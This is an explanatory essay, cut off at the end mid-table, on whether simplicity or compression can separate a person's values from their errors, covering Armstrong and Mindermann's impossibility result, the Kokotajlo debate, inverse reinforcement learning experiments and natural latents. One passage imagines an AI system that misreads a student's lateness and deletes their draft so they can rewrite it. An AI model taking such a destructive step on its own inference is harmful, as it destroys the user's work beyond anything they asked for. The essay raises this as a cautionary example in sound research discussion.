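*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* uses lossy compression to estimate the complexity of neural networks. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain a lot of random information from their initial values and from the training process. Lossless compression has to preserve this noise, so the compressed file size overstates the network's complexity. Lossy compression can remove the noise, but it requires a measure of distortion to determine what the compressed weights have to preserve.

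### Conditions that a teacher's answers need not meet

Kaarel's notes also suggest using what a learner already understands, rather than a stronger preference for short programs. For example, a teacher called Alice might call the same thing concrete on one occasion and abstract on another, even if everything is exactly one of the two. A pupil who knows that nothing is both can tell that one of her answers is wrong. If the pupil also knows that examples usually help people understand abstract things, they have a clue about which answer is wrong.

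The condition that nothing is both concrete and abstract applies to the concepts but not to Alice's opinions, so it can distinguish a theory of the concepts from a theory of Alice. Similar conditions for Anna would have to specify what makes something her preference rather than a habit. Code length alone doesn't supply these conditions, whatever the value of λ.

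## Does the shortest description of behaviour contain preferences as a separate part?

Suppose a compressor has found the shortest description of everything Anna does, including her Friday habit. An assistant could still help her if one part of the description stated what she wants and another described how she turns those wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simple explanations would lead an observer to that division. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. The only task left is to split the behaviour into wants and the process that acts on them.

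### Planners, rewards and policies

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if

p(R) = π,

which means that somebody with those wants and that way of acting on them would behave exactly as the person does.

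Ben is on a diet and chooses between fruit and cake in three situations. On Monday, he orders fruit for Friday's lunch. At the supermarket, he puts fruit in his basket. When a colleague sets both in front of him, he eats the cake. Most people would say that Ben wants to eat fruit and gives in to temptation. In the pair that expresses this, the reward is 1 for fruit and −1 for cake in all three situations. The planner picks the option with the higher reward unless the food is in front of Ben, in which case it picks the sweeter option, whatever the rewards are.

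### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove, in one line, that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This holds because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. For example, a planner with Ben's three choices written into it produces the same behaviour whether he wants fruit, cake or nothing at all. Even perfect knowledge of Ben's behaviour therefore can't rule out any account of what he wants.

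In terms of probability, the likelihood of his behaviour given a reward function is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

An observer can't calculate this without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises.

An assistant that doesn't know Ben's reward function might look for a policy that is safe whatever he wants. The *regret* of the assistant's policy σ is the best total reward available minus the total that σ earns:

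Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R).

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no policy is safe in this sense. For every policy σ, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. This follows from comparing a reward function R that allows this largest regret with its negative, −R. The total reward of σ under −R is the negative of its total under R, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst possible totals under R. That gap is the largest regret, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half of it.

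When an assistant serves Ben either fruit or cake, the largest possible regret is 2, from serving an option worth −1 instead of one worth 1. An assistant that always serves fruit has a regret of 2 if he wants cake. One that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1, half the maximum, whichever he wants.

### Simple pairs that get the wants wrong

Giving simpler hypotheses more weight usually weakens theorems of this kind. Ben's sensible pair, for instance, might be much simpler than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure each pair's Kolmogorov complexity, and they construct several compatible pairs that are simple and wrong. They call three of these degenerate and get a fourth by reversing the sensible pair, using the definition −p(R) = p(−R).

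| Pair | What Ben wants | How he acts on it | What an assistant would do for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: (p, R) | Fruit 1, cake −1 | Picks the higher reward, but the sweeter option at the table | Keep cake off the table |
| Negative: (−p, −R) | Cake 1, fruit −1 | Picks the lower reward, but the sweeter option at the table | Serve cake at every meal |
| Indifferent planner: (p_π, 0) | Nothing: 0 for every action | Follows a list of his actions | Anything at all |
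| Greedy planner: (p_g, R_π) | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | Leave everything as it is |
| Anti-greedy planner: (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Reverse all three of his choices |

All five pairs predict Ben's meals perfectly. Ben is fully rational in the greedy pair, with wants that match his every action, and as irrational as possible in the anti-greedy pair.

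The degenerate pairs are simple because each needs little beyond the policy π. A short program can apply p to R to produce π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Short programs can also turn π into each degenerate pair. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions and keeps the highest.

How short these programs are depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions, which turn any pair into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair for the same policy, or into its own negative. A language L is *c-reasonable* if no conversion F ever adds more than c bits:

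K_L(F(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c, for every pair (p, R).

By Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs in a c-reasonable language are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy. The proof converts that simplest pair, whatever it is, into each degenerate pair. If the simplest pair has a million bits and c is 100, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,100 bits. By Proposition 8, every compatible pair is within c bits of its negative, because a single conversion turns either one into the other.

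Both results depend on c being small, as it is in ordinary languages, where the operations that the conversions need, such as negation and finding a maximum, are short to write. c could be large in a contrived language with the sensible pair built in, like the languages in Muhlstein's proof.

Other measures of simplicity give similar results. One adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, so it is at no disadvantage. The greedy pair must run the policy once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward function's program avoids this. Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't exclude both pairs, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Even requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would allow a pair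 that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

### Is the sensible pair longer?

Neither proposition shows that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann separately propose that the pair people would endorse is not close to the simplest. They argue for this but don't prove it, because a sensible pair is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and formally defining those judgements would probably already solve the problem.

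They argue that a sensible pair contains far more detail than people realise. To account for anchoring, for example, it has to determine how strongly an irrelevant number influences each person's judgement of each product, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, it determines how far the person falls short of the best available action in every situation.

Much of this detail may also be missing from the policy. People who agree about what somebody did can disagree about whether it was rational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. The order of survey questions can also alter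 what people report about their own values. A particular sensible pair would therefore contain information about whoever judged the behaviour as well as whoever performed it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also point to a long history of failed attempts to infer preferences. Economists infer *revealed preferences* by assuming that people choose what they want, but that assumption implies Ben wanted his slice of cake. Philosophers have proposed other methods, all of which remain vague or disputed.

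The submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* had a formal theorem at this point, according to the published reviews. The theorem assumed that the size of a person's errors remains complex even for somebody who knows the policy. One reviewer called this a strong assumption without justification, and also objected that if c is large, an enormous number of pairs count as close to the simplest, so being among them means little. The authors' response persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was plausible, but the final paper has a conjecture in place of the theorem.

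### The comparison with physics

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L that act on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This also allows degenerate pairs. The initial conditions could be empty and the laws could state that E happens, or the initial conditions could be E itself and the laws could do nothing. Both pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest description of E, yet most philosophers of science wouldn't therefore reject simplicity as a guide to the laws of nature.

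The choice of pair matters in physics because scientists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, for example if somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the laws consist of the statement that E happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so these laws imply that posting the codes would have been harmless.

Kokotajlo used the name *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis* for the claim that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. Proposition 7 is compatible with this hypothesis. Suppose Ben's policy covers many thousands of meals, and the shortest way to write it is "apply p to R". The indifferent planner must include a copy of the policy, so its shortest program would contain the sensible planner and reward function plus a few bits of wrapping. A search that starts with the shortest programs would therefore find the sensible pair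 first.

He then answered the arguments for Conjecture 9 in turn. The first shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the simplest way to generate the policy could be just as complex. The laws of physics probably take at least a page of code, and nobody treats that as evidence against them. The second argument infers that the pair is longer because it contains extra information, but every program contains information that its output doesn't. The true laws and initial conditions also contain information about events that never happened, and they may still be the shortest description of the events that did. As for past failures, physicists haven't finished their task either, and neither they nor philosophers work by testing every program in order of length.

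Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis. A very simple program might generate a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and write out a person's policy in huge letters. The shortest description of the policy might then be to run that program and read what they wrote. A measure that penalises running time might exclude such cases. But he also expected the simplest account of a human mind to have many components rather than a planner and a reward function, leaving people to debate which of them an AI system should respect and which it should improve on.

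He gave another example in which simplicity seems to give the right answer. Someone professes to care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective charities. One explanation is that the person really does care about the poor, with a separate excuse for each of these facts. A simpler one is that the person wants to look caring. Many people would accept the simpler explanation, but a single case cannot establish a general rule.

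### Armstrong's two zip files

Armstrong answered by comparing two files, both compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into one image, and the second into that same image plus another large, complicated one. If the two images are at least partly independent, the second file must be longer.

The first image stands for the policy and the second for the *bias function*, which gives the size of the person's error in each situation. A sensible pair determines both. The degenerate pairs have trivial bias functions. Ben makes no errors according to the indifferent and greedy pairs, and makes the same error at every step according to the anti-greedy pair. The sensible pair must therefore be longer, unless a short program can compute the bias function from the policy.

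Kokotajlo objected that this exception is exactly what he was hypothesising. If the shortest program for the policy already consists of the sensible planner and reward function, the bias function adds almost no length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible. But nobody has found a simple way to compute human biases from human behaviour, and he took this as evidence that none exists. He also calculated that if a million programs no longer than the sensible one generate the policy, about 20 extra bits are enough to pick out the sensible one. The hypothesis holds only if the extra information needed is about that small.

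They also disagreed about physics. Armstrong held that physicists try to predict what happens, including what would happen under other conditions, and that with unlimited data and computing power they could predict all of this. An observer of Ben with the same resources would know his policy completely but would still have to decide what he wants. On this view, dividing a person into a planner and a reward function is an interpretation, not a natural fact.

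Another participant added that prediction doesn't require decomposition in either case, but answering counterfactuals does. Ben's policy already covers many counterfactuals, such as what he would eat if the colleague brought biscuits. It doesn't specify what he would eat if he kept his wants but lost his weakness for whatever is on the table. An assistant needs that answer to do better than imitate him. The participant expected physics to have simple laws that work the same way from any starting point, but would have been astonished to find a reward function in a human head that drives everything the person does.

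A later comment pointed out that the record of the universe shows the same laws acting on countless different states, whereas even a complete record of Ben shows his planner acting on only one reward function. An observer therefore never sees what the planner would do with another.

### Which steps survive

The theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour holds, and so does the bound on regret. Proposition 7 also holds in any language where the conversions are short, but it doesn't show that a search for the simplest pair would find a degenerate one. Conjecture 9 remains open. Armstrong's zip files illustrate what would make it true, and it is false if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is correct.

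Proposition 8 is a problem even if the hypothesis is true. Kokotajlo pointed out that "similar complexity" is not "the same complexity", and that small differences matter in Solomonoff induction. If the negative pair takes ten more bits, it gets only 1/1,024 of the original pair's weight. He thought a search would rarely settle on a theory with a needless complication, because it would have to start from the plain theory and then add the complication. But the negative pair can be written without one. In Ben's case, replacing "higher" with "lower" in the planner and swapping the rewards for fruit and cake gives a negative pair exactly as long as the original.

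Kokotajlo asked whether the same trick would discredit simplicity in every other field. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, by a co-author of the original paper, explains why it wouldn't. It compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data can change the relative probability of the two, and physicists can predict equally well with either. Ben's two pairs also make identical predictions, but the choice between them matters because an assistant that acts on the wrong one will fill his fridge with cake.

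The same problem affects the invented record of 10,000 choices, whose shortest description contains a value rule and a bias rule. As with the keyboard and the social security digits, the bias rule could describe an error or part of what the person wants. Proposition 8 adds a third reading, in which the person wants the opposite of the value rule and usually picks the worst option. The program and its predictions are the same in all three readings. The shortest description of behaviour may well contain a person's values as a separate piece of code, but the description's length doesn't identify that piece as the values, or even show whether the person is for or against what the piece describes.

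### Normative assumptions

Behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to separate a person's preferences from the planner that turns them into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a premise about what people want, or about what counts as rational, that observation can't supply. Examples are the assumption that people are fully rational and a prior probability for each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Armstrong added that the separation feels simple to us because we can understand other minds, even though it is hard to write as code.

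Armstrong argued in a later essay that such assumptions can be much shorter than the values they reveal. If they had to describe human values in full, they would be no help, because writing them down would be as hard as the original problem. He imagined a program that reads an agent's source code and searches for two components. The first maps the agent's history to a number, and the second maps the first component and the history to an action. If the program finds both and can verify that the agent always acts by running them, it returns the first as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero.

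This search program could be a page long even if the reward function it finds is vastly longer. It can't succeed with every agent, since no program can check such properties of all possible code, but it would work for many. It would return zero if run on a human brain. Armstrong hoped for a more complicated program that extracts sensible preferences from human brains. Such a program could rely on many assumptions about how people work.

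The paper uses a smaller example to show what information about the inside of a mind can add to observations of behaviour. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. In this situation, her two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

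If Alice's decisions come from a program, reading it could show whether she is trying to win or lose. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But reading the program helps only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and neurons have no labels. Seeing Alice play other hands would also help in practice, but people who draw conclusions from those hands rely on their own normative assumptions.

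### Learning biases and rewards together

Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from behaviour. Its methods normally assume a fixed model of the planner, such as Boltzmann rationality, under which people are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data instead.

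The experiments used simulated agents instead of people. The agents moved around small grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the risk of slipping, or discounted the future hyperbolically, as Anna does. There were six kinds of agent, each of which also had a noisy version, for a total of 12.

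To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids, and added one of two further assumptions. One was that the rewards were known for some grids, so the network could first learn the planner from those. The other was that the agent was nearly optimal, so the network started from a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. They compared both methods with networks that assumed a fixed planner, and with one that learned both the planner and the rewards from scratch.

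The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. The last two columns are for the hyperbolic discounter that does not foresee its own temptations.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, naive discounter | Actions predicted on new grids, naive discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
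| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The network that learned from scratch was the best predictor, but it inferred almost worthless rewards. A mild penalty on large weights, intended to keep the planner simple, didn't prevent this. The accuracy figures are modest partly because several actions are often equally good. Still, the last row is the clearest experimental case of the theorems' implication that a system can model behaviour well without separating it correctly into wants and errors.

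The two methods with extra assumptions did much better, but using a neural network as the planner reduced the reward they recovered. For an agent that planned perfectly, an exact model of the planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They recommended a compromise between learning from data and building in known human biases. All their agents were simulated, and real people probably don't plan in the same way across different tasks.

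Building in the wrong bias can also be dangerous. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late after several sleepless nights. If an AI system attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

### What behaviour reveals once the planner is fixed

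Assuming a particular planner still doesn't fully determine the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers agents that maximise reward while keeping their actions somewhat random. Their behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". This means that each state can be assigned a number, and adding the current state's number to each step's reward while subtracting the discounted number expected for the next state won't change the agent's behaviour. For example, if Ben gains five points on entering the kitchen and loses five on leaving it, the two cancel out, ignoring discounting. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to more general settings and adds that the rewards for cases that never occur can't be inferred from behaviour.

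*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out the remaining ambiguity for the three standard models of behaviour: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a model that rewards randomness in the agent's choices. For all three, the ambiguity is harmless if the assistant acts in the environment where it learned the reward, but there is no such guarantee in a new environment.

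Suppose Ben's bus is late half the time. A reward of 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late has the same average as a flat reward of 5 for taking the bus, so both explain his behaviour equally well. If a timetable change makes the bus always late, an assistant using the first reward function would find Ben another way to travel, while an assistant using the second would keep him on the bus.

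Skalse and Abate also asked what happens when the assumed planner is slightly wrong, as it always will be for people. The standard models tolerate some errors, but even a small mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers the related case of agents who, like Anna, don't discount the future at a constant rate.

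More varied observations can help with the ambiguity that remains once the planner is fixed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a theorem that if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward works in new environments even when the observer can't identify it completely. More observations don't solve the problem of an unknown planner, since Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

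Recent methods still make assumptions about the planner, but weaker ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes an upper limit on how far each agent falls short of the best possible behaviour, and finds every reward function consistent with that limit. It doesn't require a perfect agent or a model of how errors arise.

Suppose the three situations count equally. Ben falls short by 2 points if he wants fruit, all of them at the table, and by 4 if he wants cake. A limit of 3 points would therefore exclude the reversed reward function, but not the reward of zero or the one that rewards him for whatever he does, because he is perfect according to both. The limit is also a normative assumption, since knowing how far Ben falls short requires a view of what he wants. In a related setting, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents that respond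 to one another and assumes that some of the players are approximately optimal.

An agent's beliefs are also unknown. Ben may have eaten the cake because he thought it was sugar-free, in which case he made no planning error. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible in new circumstances given everything the observer has seen.

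Errors can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes that it can reach only by taking a risk. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent heads for the larger reward, and an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference. An observer who assumes the agent is rational would misjudge how much it wants the reward or minds the hole.

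## Does human text reveal which behaviour people regard as mistaken?

People write about what they want and how they fall short of it. They apologise, confess, warn their children, take back what they said last week, and argue about what is worth wanting. In a large body of text, writers have already marked many of the errors as errors, and a compressor has to encode these marks along with everything else. This is the best reason to expect a good predictor of text to separate values from errors, even if a good predictor of behaviour alone wouldn't.

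### Predicting "I shouldn't have"

Anna writes to her sister that she stopped at the kiosk for cigarettes again on Friday. Her sister asks about the nicotine patches, and Anna replies, "They're still in the drawer. I shouldn't have gone." A month later, she writes that she stopped at the pharmacy for patches again on Friday and adds, "I should have started months ago." By then both trips are part of her Friday routine, so a predictor that tracked only how often she makes each one couldn't tell which remark would follow which trip.

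For Anna alone, a predictor could store an association between kiosks and regret. This doesn't work for people in general, because a smoker who is happy to smoke expresses no regret about the kiosk. A dieter regrets a slice of cake, while someone recovering from anorexia describes the same slice with pride. A predictor would need a different list of regretted acts for each writer, but one short rule that compares the act with what the writer wants covers all of them.

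The record of 10,000 choices shows how much such a rule can save. In that example, the person departs from the value rule in 14% of choices, through random slips and a bias that a recognisable feature triggers. Suppose the person now adds a comment after each choice, and expresses regret after 80% of the departures and 2% of the other choices. The cost of encoding the comments depends on what the compressor uses to predict them:

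| Basis for predicting regret | Bits for the comments |
|---|---|
| The overall rate of regret | 5,550 |
| Whether the situation has the feature that triggers the bias | 3,700 |
| Whether the choice departs from the value rule | 2,230 |

The last option needs hardly any extra code, because the model already contains the value rule and only has to compare that rule's answer with the choice. The shortest description therefore also uses the value rule, but not the bias rule, as the standard by which the person judges the choices. When the record contained only choices, nothing in the program distinguished a rule for values from a rule for errors.

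The impossibility theorem still applies, because writing a comment is also behaviour. Someone could want the opposite of what the value rule recommends, usually fail to get it, and express regret when they succeed. An observer can rule this out only by assuming that people who express regret usually mean it, which is a normative assumption, but a very short one. Armstrong has suggested that an AI system that understands human concepts well might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

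Text would be an even better source if people learned their values from language. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the brain learns largely from language and then connects to behaviour. The essay describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

### Is theory of mind part of the shortest description?

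Armstrong warned that the split between wants and errors seems simple only to those who already understand other minds, but his remark can also support the case for text. A theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people think and want, might take a great many bits to describe. It also helps predict novels, gossip, court reports and letters, so a compressor of all human writing could save many times that number of bits by including it. Once the model contains this theory, splitting Anna's behaviour into wants and errors would take few additional bits.

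Armstrong doesn't think that prediction leads to the human way of separating values from mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* defends his view that preferences are an interpretation and not a fact about a person. Empathy helps people predict one another because their goals and their understanding of other people's goals evolved together. He argues that for an observer without empathy, the interpretation is complicated, much as "Thor is angry" is a more complicated explanation of lightning than electromagnetism. He imagines an AI system that has read all of Wikipedia and predicts people perfectly, and he thinks it could "still conclude that humans are fully rational" without being wrong.

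A commenter called Veedrac, whose earlier objection had prompted the essay, replied with a comparison to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and both versions are equally simple, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac argued, the fact that many reward functions fit Anna's behaviour shows that the functions are arbitrary, but not that she has no preferences. Armstrong still denied that an outside observer would have to attribute any particular preferences to her. He thought it was enough that people can define their preferences by their own empathy and self-reflection. In his view, designers would have to build this ability into an AI system so that it divides behaviour as people do.

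A text predictor can't avoid the human interpretation so easily, even if Armstrong is right that it is only an interpretation. People constantly interpret behaviour this way and write down their conclusions. Whether Anna's sister sees the cigarettes as a lapse or a choice is a fact about the sister, and it affects what the sister types next. A predictor with too little computing power to simulate the sister's brain would benefit greatly from representing the interpretation itself, and would then contain a model of how people attribute desires to one another. This doesn't settle whether anything built on the predictor would act on those attributions.

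### Would different learners form the same categories?

A predictor could forecast every "I shouldn't have" and still use categories that no person would recognise. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make the same predictions with entirely different internal structures. But babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of likely meanings before hearing a word. According to the natural abstraction view, many categories are part of the structure of the environment, and different learners will tend to converge on them.

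Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when such convergence is certain. They consider two agents that make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, which is a quantity in its model that it doesn't observe directly. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
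2. Redundancy: either observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

For example, the temperature of a gas in a sealed container can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas, and portions that are far apart have nothing else in common.

Suppose the first agent uses a natural latent and the second uses any latent that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's latent is then a function of the second's. The second agent's latent must capture everything the observations share, and redundancy means that this includes the first agent's latent. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because the second agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, and a latent that is certain to be translatable must therefore be computable from each of them alone.

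The theorem also holds approximately. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits.

Similar reasoning applies to shortest programs. Suppose a customer in a foreign bar and the bartender both use Solomonoff induction. The customer points at a stranger's drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender pours what the customer had in mind. If the customer had been classifying drinks by colour and the bartender by strength, a request for the blue drink might have produced an equally strong pink one. The standard theory of description length can't explain why the customer and bartender agree, because its results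 cover the length of the shortest program but not the categories it uses.

The missing piece is a condition on how a description divides its bits between several pieces of data. A less technical essay, also called *Natural Latents*, describes two pictures with the same green lines, to which each artist has added random purple lines. Suppose that the green lines take 300 bits to describe and each set of purple lines takes 200. The table shows the bits needed with different choices of what to put in the shared part of the description:

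| Shared part | First picture alone | Second picture alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| The green lines | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| The green lines and the first picture's purple lines | 500 | 700 | 700 |

Only the green lines give the shortest description in every column. If two ideal compressors each find a shared part that gives the shortest description in every column, a short program can convert either one's version into the other's. In the bar example, the shared part would be something like a recipe, and the rest would describe the accidental details of each glass.

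However, minimising only the total for both pictures doesn't favour the second row over the third, just as it doesn't favour the minimal sufficient statistic over a more complex one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system will tend to represent natural latents if it has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel, but don't prove it. Natural latents also don't exist for most sets of data. Even where they do, people may have reasons to use other categories. A driver, for example, has a reason to classify drinks by alcohol content, whatever else they have in common.

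Naturalness can separate Anna's wish to quit smoking from her typos, but not from her smoking habit. If we divide her messages into two halves of several years each, both halves reveal the wish, so it meets the redundancy condition. But both also reveal the Friday cigarettes, her sister's name and her favourite jokes. A latent that left out the Friday habit would fail the mediation condition, because the first half would still help to predict the purchases in the second. The natural latent for the two halves therefore contains everything stable about her, including both the wish and the habit, but not the typo "smokign".

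### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation can divide stable information further. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski explains it with an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Facts about differential equations should go in their own notebook, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If they were copied into the notebook for each subject instead, a clerk with questions on both would fetch them twice.

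Demski contrasts this with ordinary compression, which isn't judged on whether one question can be answered without decompressing all the data. He points out that the shortest program for some data could be an "incomprehensible mess" rather than the beautiful scientific theory people tend to imagine.

Suppose the questions about Anna are whether she will keep her doctor's appointment, what she will buy on Friday evening, and what she will write to her sister on Saturday. Simplifying, her wish to quit helps answer the first and third questions, and her habit helps answer the second and third. If one notebook held both, the clerk would have to fetch the habit even when asked only about the appointment. The best arrangement keeps them in separate notebooks, which ordinary compression doesn't require.

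Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect arrangements for the same questions must approximately correspond. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* shows that a natural latent is a special case, with one notebook for what all the questions share and one for each question's own details. It also gives the condition for a perfect arrangement, which is demanding: anyone who knows the answer to one question must be able to work out the contents of every shared notebook that helps answer it. A single appointment with a doctor doesn't reveal that Anna wants to stop smoking, so each question would have to cover a long stretch of her life.

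The same essay gives an example with 36 data points that form clusters. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts each token. It scores perfectly on the whole sequence but very badly on most smaller sets of points. A model with separate variables for the clusters scores far better on those sets. A model can therefore predict excellently and still be poorly arranged.

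Demski lists several limits of the theory. It ignores how much computation is needed, and for some data no arrangement comes close to perfect. The guarantee of shared concepts also assumes shared questions or, as *condensation and relevance* puts it, agreement on some observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. And although condensation can keep Anna's wish and her habit in separate notebooks, it doesn't label which is which. If she liked to visit her mother every Sunday, that wish could have the same kind of notebook as the Friday cigarettes.

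### Whose judgement, and after how much thought?

Comments like Anna's could supply the labels, but judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and with the order of the questions, as the previous section described. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people are partly blind to their own biases. They also reject asking people how rational they have been, because the answers depend on how the issue is presented.

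People can disagree about cases and still share a concept, just as gardeners might cut a rose from its bush at different points but agree on what roses are. People's judgements about irrationality also often coincide. A compressor can use both the agreement and the disagreement by storing a common notion of a mistake and how each kind of writer applies it. This would give a family of dividing lines between values and errors. Anna, her sister and her doctor might each draw a different one, and somebody would still have to decide whose line an assistant should follow.

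Another difficulty is that text records what people say, which isn't always what they would endorse on reflection. People say "you shouldn't have" to thank someone for a present, and often say "I really shouldn't" just before taking a second slice of cake. Telling these phrases apart from real regret can improve prediction, because they lead to different messages later on. People who say "you shouldn't have" don't usually go on to ask for fewer presents, whereas Anna goes on to buy patches.

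Errors that nobody notices are a bigger problem. The buyer whose social security number raised the amount they would pay for the keyboard doesn't know that it happened, so they never write about regretting it. If the person in the example of 10,000 choices regretted the slips but never the biased choices, the best predictor of regret would be a departure from the value and bias rules combined. The part of the program that looked like the person's values would then contain the bias.

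Text contains some information about errors that people don't notice themselves making. Psychologists have written about anchoring at length, and other writers have described changing their minds after learning about such effects. A predictor that models how people's judgements shift after an argument or a new fact might be able to forecast what the buyer would say after reading the research. But it would be extrapolating from cases where people reflected for an hour or a year. The text can't include the conclusions of reflection that hasn't taken place, or a record of mistakes that only later generations will recognise.

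### Are values simple enough to find?

All of this assumes that a person's values can be described more compactly than the whole person. Sceptics have suggested that there may be no natural core of human values simpler than a detailed model of people's biases. On one such view, a person's wants are many separate influences on decisions, such as a pull towards ice cream whenever some is nearby. Such a pull is both a want and a way of acting on it, so a description of the person would not naturally separate the two.

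*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay from 2026, argues that values must have a simple structure if anyone is to learn them at all. Its calculation uses a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on the number of demonstrations, m, that a system needs to watch in order to perform about as well as the person it is watching:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here k is the number of features that the reward depends on, ε is the allowed shortfall in performance, δ is the chance of failure, and γ expresses how much the future counts. The essay sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives these figures:

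| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
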